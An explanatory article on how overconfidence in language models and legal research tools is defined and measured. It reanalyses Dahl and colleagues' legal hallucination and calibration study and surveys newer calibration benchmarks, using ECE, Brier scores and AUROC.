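# Overconfidence in language models and legal research tools, and how recalibration corrects it

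## What confidence, hallucination and calibration mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. If the text is a question, the continuation reads as an answer, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Lawyers and people without lawyers now ask these models legal questions, through general chatbots such as ChatGPT or through research products that legal publishers have built on them. A model is overconfident when its certainty is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. That certainty may be a percentage the model writes out, or it may show only in the model's giving the same answer every time. Recalibration is done outside the model. Someone checks a batch of answers, compares the results with the model's confidence scores, and fits a rule that moves later scores closer to the real rate of correct answers.

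*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest legal evidence. It tested four models on questions about US federal court cases and concluded that the models struggle to gauge their own certainty unless someone corrects their confidence scores afterward. How widely that conclusion applies depends on what counts as a wrong answer and where the confidence score comes from, because the same model can look well or badly calibrated under different choices.

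### From token probabilities to an answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next given all the text so far, written Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model learned these probabilities from its training text, so a high probability means that a token is a likely continuation. Likely continuations often produce true statements but sometimes produce false ones.

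Temperature is the setting that controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely token. The software divides the model's raw scores (the logits) by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling. Suppose that a model, asked who wrote a nineteenth-century Supreme Court opinion, gives Justice Story a probability of 0.6, Justice McLean 0.3 and Justice Taney 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, and the result is the "greedy" answer, although Dahl and colleagues note that some randomness can persist for technical reasons. They ran most of their tests at temperature 0, to show that models produce falsehoods even under the most conservative setting.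 If McLean wrote the opinion, the greedy answer is Story, and it will be Story tomorrow as well. (Temperature scaling, a method for correcting confidence scores, borrows the same division for a different purpose and does not make answers more or less random.)

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to draw on, so it doesn't have to answer from training alone. The software first searches a document collection, either by keyword or by embeddings, which are numerical representations that place passages of similar meaning near each other. It then adds the passages it finds to the prompt with the question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, illustrate the difference with a request for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. Without retrieval, the model relies on what it learned in training, which may be very little for an obscure case, so it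 can produce a realistic-looking year that is wrong. With retrieval, the software looks up the case in a legal database and gives the model the record to answer from. The model still writes token by token, and retrieval by itself adds no step that checks the answer or measures how certain it is.

### Two ways for a legal answer to be false

Dahl and colleagues sort hallucinations by whether the answer is unfaithful to the prompt, the training text or the facts of the world. A summary that misdescribes an opinion the user pasted in is an example of the first kind. The second kind includes arguments with no basis in the training text, which a lawyer looking for a new analogy might welcome. The third kind includes misstatements of the law, and Dahl and colleagues study only this kind, on the ground that no lawyer can tolerate it. They also point out that one kind of faithfulness can conflict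 with another. If a user asks about a justice's dissent in a case where that justice did not dissent, an answer that accepts the premise will be false.

For a chatbot answering from memory, it may be enough to check whether its answers are true. Legal research tools also cite sources, and a cited source may not support a claim even when the claim is true. Magesh and colleagues therefore score each answer for correctness and, if it is correct, for groundedness, meaning whether the cited authority supports the key claims. The table applies their scheme to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

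| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No such right exists | Incorrect | Not scored | Hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not scored | Incomplete |

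Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it states something false or claims that a source supports a point it does not support, such as citing *Miranda*, a case about police interrogation, for a point about marriage. A single false statement makes an answer incorrect, but a true answer that covers only part of the question still counts as correct. Computer scientists often call any answer "grounded" if it sticks to the documents the search returned. Under Magesh and colleagues' stricter definition, an answer that faithfully reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded, because a lawyer could not rely on it.

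Vendors have used narrower definitions of hallucination, which greatly affect what they can claim. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve the word for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues think can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. They observe that a tool could meet that standard perfectly by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query.

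Dahl and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a non-hallucination, and Magesh and colleagues count it as an incomplete answer. Under either scheme, a tool can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions, so the rate alone does not measure how many useful answers the user got.

The definition of an error also determines what a confidence score estimates. In the *Miranda* row, a score of 0.95 would be reasonable as the probability that the right exists, but far too high as the probability that the whole answer, including the citation, is correct. The same scores may therefore appear well calibrated if researchers check only whether the conclusion is true, but overconfident if they also check the citations.

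### Where the confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that researchers or users treat as the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The score commonly comes from one of three sources, which sometimes give different scores for the same answer.

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the model's probability for that exact string is their product, about 0.68. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be the probability of the letter the model picks. The weakness of this measure is that it applies to only one wording of an answer. "Justice Story" and "Joseph Story wrote it" make the same claim, but they divide the probability between them. Long answers also score low because of their length unless the researcher adjusts for it.

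Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read these probabilities. For closed models, which run on a vendor's servers, access depends on the vendor. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes a setting that returns the log probability of each token in the answer, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Newer models often lack this setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so token probabilities may be available from them, but only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and evaluators have to check the rule for each new release.

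Sampling agreement measures confidence using only a model's answers. A researcher asks the same question many times at a temperature above zero and calculates the share of replies that match the main answer. If 15 of 20 name Justice Story, the score is 0.75. Dahl and colleagues used this score for their calibration results. The reasoning is that a model should put most of its probability on one answer when it has learned the fact well, and spread it over more answers when it is guessing, so guesses should vary between runs. Names and dates are easy to match, but for a paragraph on a case's holding, a person or another model must judge whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing.

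Agreement depends on temperature as well as on the model. In the example of the nineteenth-century opinion, the score for Story over many samples would be about 0.6 at temperature 1, 0.78 at temperature 0.5 and 0.47 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 it would be 1 for any question. The model's knowledge is the same in every case. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model repeats, because a model that makes the same mistake in every sample gets a perfect score. When asked for the later history of Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 tended to reply that the litigation ended with the Supreme Court's decision. Dahl and colleagues warn that this may be untrue, since the Court often sends cases back to lower courts.

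With a closed model the method mainly costs money, because the customer pays for every sampled reply. But vendors are withdrawing control over temperature, as they are with token probabilities. The removal rule in *Using GPT-6* covers temperature too. OpenRouter relays requests to many vendors' models, and its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* has the same entry for Claude 5 Sonnet. An evaluator can still repeat a question and count the replies, but cannot control how much they vary or sample two vendors' models under the same settings. Commercial legal tools are even harder to sample. Magesh and colleagues had to enter their queries by hand through the providers' web pages, and doing that 20 times per question would be laborious.

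Stated confidence, which the technical literature calls verbalized confidence, is a number the model writes when the user asks how confident it is. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, adds to each four-choice question a request for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, with 25 standing for a blind guess. The method needs only one reply and works on any model that can follow the instruction. But the number is generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the token probabilities of the answer. *Confidence Bench* cautions that it may partly reflect the phrasing of the prompt or the model's training to follow instructions. A model could name Justice Story in 12 of 20 runs and write "95" each time. Its sampling agreement would then be 0.6 and its stated confidence 0.95, so anyone who calls a model overconfident needs to specify which score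 they mean.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Scores are calibrated when they match the rate of success:

Pr(correct | confidence = c) = c

for every value c that the scores take. Of the answers at 0.8, 80% should be correct, and of the answers at 0.3, 30%. Calibration belongs to a collection of answers. A single answer is right or wrong, and neither outcome proves that 0.8 was a bad number for it.

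The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the share of correct answers and the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers nᵦ that it holds:

ECE = Σᵦ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Zero is perfect. Suppose that a model answers 100 legal questions and uses only two confidence levels.

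| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 36 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. A user who trusted the scores would expect 74 correct answers (54 from the first row and 20 from the second) but get 52.

The bars around each gap in the formula stand for absolute value, so the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. If 24 of the 40 answers in the second row were correct, their accuracy would be 0.6 at a confidence of 0.5, which is underconfidence, but the ECE would still be 0.22. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed figure, the calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus overall accuracy. It is 0.74 − 0.52 = 0.22 for the original answers and 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14 for the changed ones. A positive calibration gap means overconfidence on the whole. Errors in opposite directions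 cancel, however, so a model could have a calibration gap of zero while being miscalibrated at every confidence level.

Wide bins cause a related problem. If an evaluator put all 100 changed answers in one bin, the same cancellation would happen inside it, and the ECE would fall from 0.22 to 0.14 with no change in the model. Very narrow bins have the opposite effect. Each holds few answers, so its measured accuracy can differ from the true rate by chance. The query set of Magesh and colleagues has 202 questions, or about 20 answers per bin if ten bins are filled equally. If the true accuracy in a bin of 20 answers is 0.6, the measured accuracy will typically differ from it by about 0.11 by chance. Because ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, small samples make even well-calibrated scores look worse than they are. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of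 equal width, warn that the result is sensitive to that choice, and add a smoothed version without hard boundaries. Two published ECE figures are comparable only if the evaluators binned the answers in much the same way.

### Discrimination and the Brier score

If we replace the model's scores with a confidence of 0.52 for all 100 of the original answers, the ECE is zero, because exactly 52 of them are correct. But the user can no longer use the scores to decide which answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a constant score equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

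The constant score lacks discrimination, the tendency of correct answers to score higher than wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

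The example has 52 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, which make 2,496 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 864 of them (36 × 24), the correct answer scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. In another 1,248 the scores tie, and in the remaining 384 the wrong answer scores higher. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (864 + 624) / 2,496, or about 0.60. That is weak, but a lawyer could still use it. The answers at 0.9 are right 60% of the time and those at 0.5 only 40%, so it makes sense to check the second group first. With the constant score, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. AUROC does not measure calibration, however. Halving every score in the example, to 0.45 and 0.25, leaves it unchanged because the answers stay in the same order.

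The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected result. If an answer has a true chance p of being correct and its score is c, the expected penalty is

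p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

and this is smallest when c equals p. The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty in the answer itself, which no choice of score can remove. The term (c − p)² is the price of a score that departs from the true chance.

The 100 answers have a Brier score of 0.298, of which 0.24 comes from the uncertainty within the two groups and 0.058 from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The constant score of 0.52 does better, at about 0.25, even though it doesn't distinguish between answers, because the original scores' penalty for overconfidence outweighs the benefit of their slight discrimination. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two groups would have done better than both, at 0.24.

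ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration, which is fair only up to a point. Their baseline is a blind guesser on four-choice questions who always says 25% and scores 0.1875. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% is just as well calibrated and twice as accurate, and it scores 0.25. The guesser comes out ahead because an answer that is probably wrong leaves less uncertainty than one that could go either way.

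## How overconfidence was measured on legal questions

The legal evidence on overconfidence starts with Dahl and colleagues, who tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 (the chat version with 13 billion parameters). Newer models have replaced all four, so their error rates are a poor guide to the tools lawyers use now. The study still matters for its size and method, and because it found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, which error rates alone would not have shown. Fabricated law also remains a problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number is growing each year.

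### Fourteen tasks and 15,000 cases

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 published cases from each level of the US federal courts: the district courts, which hold trials, the courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court. They balanced the sample by year and, for the lower courts, by circuit or state, so it contains many old and obscure cases. They then tested the models on these cases with fourteen tasks, some of which applied only to certain courts.

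| Complexity | What the model had to supply |
|---|---|
| Low | Whether the case exists; the court that decided it; its citation; the author of the opinion |
| Moderate | Whether the court affirmed or reversed; a quotation; a case that the opinion cites; the year a later decision overruled it |
| High | Whether two cases agree; the facts; the procedural posture; the later history; the core legal question; the central holding |

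For the first nine tasks, the last of which was to judge whether two cases agree, the researchers could look up the right answers in databases of case metadata. These included the Supreme Court Database and Shepard's Citations, which records how later cases treat earlier ones. The models' training text probably included the court opinions but not these databases.

No such record exists for the other five tasks, so the researchers asked each question twice at temperature 1 and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be true, so the share of contradictions is a minimum hallucination rate. On 100 test queries, GPT-4's judgments matched those of two of the researchers about as well as the two matched each other. Other detection methods also treat consistent answers as true. Dahl and colleagues didn't, because that would assume the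 models were calibrated, which they doubted.

They asked the questions both alone ("zero-shot") and after three examples with answers ("few-shot"). Altogether they ran more than 800,000 queries, over 200,000 per model. On the nine tasks with recorded answers, the few-shot hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the same researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study without GPT-4, gives a range of 69% to 88%.

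These averages combine very different results. GPT-4 named the right court for every Supreme Court case, but the prompt included a citation to the *U.S. Reports*, which contains only Supreme Court decisions. It named the wrong court for 49% of cases from the courts of appeals, where it had to choose among 13 courts, and for 83% of district court cases, where it had to choose among 94. None of the models did much better than chance at saying whether a court affirmed or reversed. Within the Supreme Court sample, hallucinations were much less common for roughly the most prominent tenth of cases, and most common for the oldest and newest decisions. Lawyers would therefore have met more errors than the averages suggest when working on ordinary district court matters, and fewer if they mostly asked about leading cases.

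Dahl and colleagues also asked the models what justices had argued in dissents they never wrote. People without lawyers may not notice this kind of false premise. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the premise 69% of the time and PaLM 2 99% of the time. Llama 2 never accepted it, but often because it denied that the case or the justice existed.

### Ten samples per answer

Three of the four models were closed and did not reveal their token probabilities, so Dahl and colleagues used sampling agreement as the confidence score. For the author of a Supreme Court opinion, the test worked like this:

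1. The model answers at temperature 0.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1.
3. The share of the ten replies that match the first answer becomes its confidence score.
4. They compare the first answer with the author on record and mark it right or wrong.
5. They sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculate the ECE, then subtract an estimate of how much chance variation has inflated it.

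A confidence score based on ten samples is imprecise. If a model would give a certain answer 60% of the time, ten replies will produce a score between 0.4 and 0.8 about 90% of the time. Chance can therefore make a score look overconfident or underconfident, so some of the measured error comes from the small number of samples. This noise has much less effect on mean confidence over thousands of answers.

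The task-by-task calibration results cover seven of the nine tasks with recorded answers. They leave out the two tasks that ask for a quotation or a cited case, perhaps because ten different replies could all be correct. The column headings give a sample of 100 cases, but the standard errors are mostly around 0.005, which fits a sample of 5,000.

Pooled over tasks, the ECE before rescaling was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. Dahl and colleagues then tried rescaling, which lowered the pooled ECE of all four models.

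### Why GPT-4 did worse than two weaker models

A model that is slightly more accurate than another but repeats its answers much more often will have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. This happened when the models had to name the author of Supreme Court opinions. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was wrong 79.9% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.454. It almost never declined to answer, so its accuracy was about 0.201. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 0.65 (0.201 + 0.454), meaning that its answers recurred in six or seven of the ten samples on average.

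The table shows this calculation for all four models. The last column gives the highest mean confidence consistent with the published figures, because any underconfidence among the answers would make the actual mean lower.

| Model | Wrong author | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 0.454 | 0.655 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.0% | 0.347 | 0.517 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9% | 0.142 | 0.283 |
| Llama 2 | 88.1% | 0.454 | 0.573 |

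The models' error rates differ by no more than about eight points, so most of the difference in ECE comes from how often each model repeated the same answer. PaLM 2 was six points less accurate than GPT-4, but its answers varied much more from sample to sample. Its confidence scores were therefore low, as they should have been for answers that were mostly wrong.

District court citations from PaLM 2 are an extreme case of this. With examples in the prompt, the model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.001, but it was useless for the task because it got 99.9% of the citations wrong. A citation consists of a volume, a reporter and a page, and a model that has not learned the right one can produce thousands of plausible combinations. PaLM 2's samples almost never matched its first answer, so its confidence was close to zero, as was its accuracy.

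When a model has to name a judge, it has fewer plausible answers to choose from, and some are much more likely than others. Dahl and colleagues counted how often each model credited each justice with a Supreme Court opinion and compared the counts with the real ones. All four models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favored Joseph Story and PaLM 2 favored John McLean, though Stanford HAI attributes the preference for Story to GPT-3.5. A model with such a default can give the same name in most of its samples without having learned who wrote the opinion, so the agreement score mostly reflects the strength of the default. Dahl and colleagues give the same explanation for the high ECE on naming courts, where the models also favored the best-known names on a limited list.

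Dahl and colleagues write that calibration is poorer in the lower courts, which is true for naming the court but not for GPT-4's answers about authors and citations. GPT-4's ECE for naming authors fell from 0.454 at the Supreme Court to 0.357 at the courts of appeals and 0.320 at the district courts, and its ECE for citations fell too. It was wrong about the author more often in these courts, with error rates above 90%, but it repeated itself less, and its mean confidence was at most about 0.4 at both levels. One likely reason is that the lower courts have had far more judges than the Supreme Court has had justices, so GPT-4 has no single name to default to as strongly.

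Dahl and colleagues conclude that when GPT-4 hallucinates, it is more likely to mislead users than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. This is true of a user who asks again and takes the same answer as confirmation. A user who asks only once sees one fluent answer from any of the models and can't tell how often it would recur. PaLM 2's lower ECE also doesn't show that its scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and Dahl and colleagues don't report an AUROC, which would measure this.

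### Was the error always overconfidence?

Dahl and colleagues write that "in all cases" the models' confidence was too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, but their tables can still be used to check the claim. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the overconfidence in any bin can't exceed the share of wrong answers in it. Averaged over the bins, overconfidence can therefore add no more to the ECE than the overall error rate. If the ECE is larger than the error rate, some of it must come from underconfidence.

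PaLM 2 fails this test on the simplest task, which asks whether a case exists. On district court cases without examples in the prompt, it was wrong 1.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.183. At most 0.016 of that can be overconfidence, so at least 0.167 is underconfidence. Its mean confidence must have been between 0.80 and 0.83, while its accuracy was 0.984. PaLM 2 confirmed nearly every case at temperature 0 but gave a different reply about one time in five at temperature 1. Noise from the ten samples can't explain the gap between confidence and accuracy because it doesn't shift the mean, and abstentions can't explain it because PaLM 2 never abstained on this task. The version published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* kept both figures and the claim about the direction of the miscalibration.

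On this task, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 both have an ECE above their error rate at all three court levels and with both kinds of prompt. For GPT-3.5 without examples in the prompt, the difference is only a few thousandths.

Four other results, all for GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, appear to break the limit by a wide margin. They come from the either-or questions of whether a court affirmed or reversed and whether two cases agree. These results are probably not evidence of underconfidence. In each, the published error rate is exactly 0.500 with a standard error of 0.000, which is impossible for an ordinary share of thousands of right and wrong answers. Averaging the error rates for the two possible answers gives this result when a model always gives the same answer. Llama 2's ECE of 0.564 for whether two cases agree fits this explanation, because about 57% of the pairs did agree and a model that always answered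 "disagree" would have been wrong that often.

The existence task also shows how much measured calibration depends on the choice of questions. Every case in the main test was real, so "yes" was always right. In a separate test, Dahl and colleagues used invented cases, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. GPT-3.5 confirmed 96.8% of the fake district court cases, although its ECE on the real ones was 0.004. On an even mix of real and fake cases, it would have been right about half the time, and its ECE would have been close to 0.5 if it had repeated its "yes" as consistently for the fake cases as for the real ones.

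Similarly, underconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of right answers. Much of the overconfidence can be confirmed this way. When asked who wrote Supreme Court opinions, GPT-4 was right 20% of the time, so overconfidence must account for at least 0.25 of its ECE of 0.454. Llama 2 named the right author for 0.7% of cases from the courts of appeals, so overconfidence must account for nearly all of its ECE of 0.656.

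Pooling the tasks gives a further clue about whether they err in the same direction, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If every task erred in the same direction, pooling would leave the average gap about the same. The table compares the pooled ECE with a simple average of the few-shot ECEs for each task and court level, excluding the small set of overruled cases.

| Model | Pooled ECE | Average over tasks and courts |
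|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.147 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.437 |

For GPT-4 and Llama 2, the two figures nearly match, as expected if the models were overconfident almost everywhere. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the pooled figure is about a third lower. The comparison is rough because the bins may differ between tasks, but it suggests that errors in opposite directions made these two models look better calibrated than they were. The existence task is too small a part of the total to explain the whole drop, so the models were probably sometimes underconfident on other tasks too.

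The ranking of the four models is the same in both columns. The term "overconfident" also fits GPT-4 and Llama 2 overall, and all four models when they name judges, but it does not fit every task. Another researcher could settle the remaining cases by calculating the signed gap in each bin. Dahl and colleagues have released the models' raw responses, and RegLab, the Stanford group behind the study, includes a sample of the cases in its public deposit, *legal hallucinations paper data*.

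Nearly half of Llama 2's very high average in the table comes from the existence task. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2 answered that virtually none of the 15,000 real cases existed, and it repeated that answer in almost every sample. Without the examples, it answered that 16% to 30% of them did not exist, depending on the court. The model may have copied the last of the three example answers, which was "No". If the existence task is excluded, Llama 2's average falls to about 0.30 and GPT-4's rises to 0.23. Llama 2 is still the worst of the four, but the gap is much smaller.

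### What happens when refusals count as successes

Dahl and colleagues count abstentions as non-hallucinations and say they were rare and did not affect the findings, which is true of most tasks but not of citations. The table shows GPT-4's few-shot results, with the share of correct answers calculated from the other two columns.

| Court | Hallucinated | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 68.9% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
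| Courts of appeals | 46.8% | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| District courts | 27.0% | 72.9% | 0.1% |

GPT-4 hallucinated less often as the courts became more obscure, but only because it declined to answer more often. Its correct citations fell from a few to almost none. PaLM 2 also got only about 0.1% of district court citations right, but it never declined, so its hallucination rate was 99.9%, compared with 27% for GPT-4. That difference comes entirely from how often each model declined to answer. GPT-4's behavior is clearly preferable for a lawyer, who loses little from a refusal but may face sanctions for a fabricated citation.

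That willingness depended heavily on the prompt. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from a lower court opinion without giving examples, it abstained every time, so its hallucination rate was zero. When they gave it three examples, it never abstained and every quotation was wrong. They prefer few-shot prompts, which include examples, partly because the examples overcome the reluctance to answer that vendors train into commercial models, and so reveal more of what the model has learned. But these prompts also raise the measured hallucination rate whenever the model has learned nothing useful.

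Dahl and colleagues do not make clear whether the ECE counts abstentions as wrong or right. Their formula compares the model's answer with the recorded one, which would make an abstention wrong. But they also describe the ECE as a comparison between confidence and hallucination rates, which count an abstention as a success. GPT-4's ECE for district court citations was 0.099. If abstentions count as wrong, its mean confidence was at most 0.10, so its replies rarely matched one another. If they count as right, its mean confidence was between about 0.63 and 0.83, and the low ECE would mostly reflect GPT-4 consistently declining to answer.

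## Whether newer models still overestimate themselves

Newer models still overestimate themselves on hard questions, but by very different amounts, and many underestimate themselves on easy ones. The evidence comes from tests that researchers and companies ran in 2025 and 2026. Most of these tests use stated confidence, and none repeats Dahl and colleagues' questions about federal cases. The legal calibration figures from 2024 therefore still describe only four models from 2023.

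### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) compares 11 models. Five are marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six are chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All 11 are from 2024 or 2025, so they are newer than Dahl and colleagues' four models but older than the current flagships.

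The 11 models answered six sets of questions and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The table averages the published results across models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | 59% | 84% |
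| LifeEval | Estimating a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Judging an answer that the researchers supplied | 52% | 69% |

Michael and colleagues report overall confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Weighting the table by the number of questions gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same nine-point gap. The gap depends on the mix of questions. A test of only SciQ and SAT-EN would have led to the conclusion that models underestimate themselves.

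The LSAT puzzles contain no law; a typical one asks for a valid schedule of student reports under a list of conditions. Average accuracy was 59%, but no model scored near that. Four models solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles, and the other seven solved 29% to 45%. Those seven were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. GPT-4o, for example, was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. Among the four strong models, o3 was underconfident: it was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 82%. Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 puzzles that every model answered in a usable form, so chance could move the weaker models' accuracy by about ten points either way, but their overconfidence was much larger than that.

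Whether a model was labeled "reasoning" did not predict how well it did. Both Claude Sonnet models were in the weak group and Gemini 2.5 Flash was in the strong group, possibly because the Claude models reason at length only when the user turns that feature on.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, because reading passages and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty. In one question, the model must estimate the age at death of an American man who has lived at least 25 years, and give the probability that its estimate is within five years of the truth. The sample reply gives an estimate of 78 and a confidence of 0.35.

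US Social Security life tables supply the true probability. The man's age at death must fall between 73 and 83, so the researchers take each age i in that range, multiply the chance of surviving from 25 to that age (Sᵢ) by the chance of dying at it (qᵢ), and add the results:

p = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for i from 73 to 83

If the sum were 0.30, the model would be overconfident by 0.05. Most tests show only whether an answer was right, but LifeEval has a true probability for every answer.

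The researchers varied the person's sex, the minimum age and the margin of error. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose less than the true probability did, so the models were overconfident with the one-year margin and underconfident with the 20-year margin.

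The models were about equally good at estimating the ages. Ten of the 11 scored between 53% and 55%, and even perfect estimates would have scored only 56.8%. Their confidence differed much more. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability of being correct averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and barely fell on harder questions. A high correlation means that confidence follows difficulty, but confidence could still be too high throughout. The reasoning models' confidence was also closer to their accuracy, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

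Some of that advantage may come from memory, since the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had a model check the written reasoning, and it found that about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific table values, as did 50% of those from o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never used them, and its ECE was 0.037 on the answers with no sign of the tables, so memory can't account for the whole difference. Sonnet 3.7's good calibration didn't carry over to the LSAT puzzles, where its confidence was 81% and its accuracy 42%.

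### How much later generations have improved

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in July 2026. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model has no way to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. The researchers scored a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, so a model could not improve its result by skipping hard questions.

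The table lists the three best models and the five that scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score of a blind guesser who always states 25% confidence. The fourth column shows the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. That score is harder to beat than 0.1875 for the top three models and easier for the other five.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | With constant confidence | ECE |
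|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
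| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The Brier score favors the blind guesser, so losing to that guesser is weaker evidence against a model than it sounds. Compared with constant confidence, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do better, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 do about as well, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does far worse. Its users would have been better off ignoring its individual confidence scores and remembering that it is right about 55% of the time.

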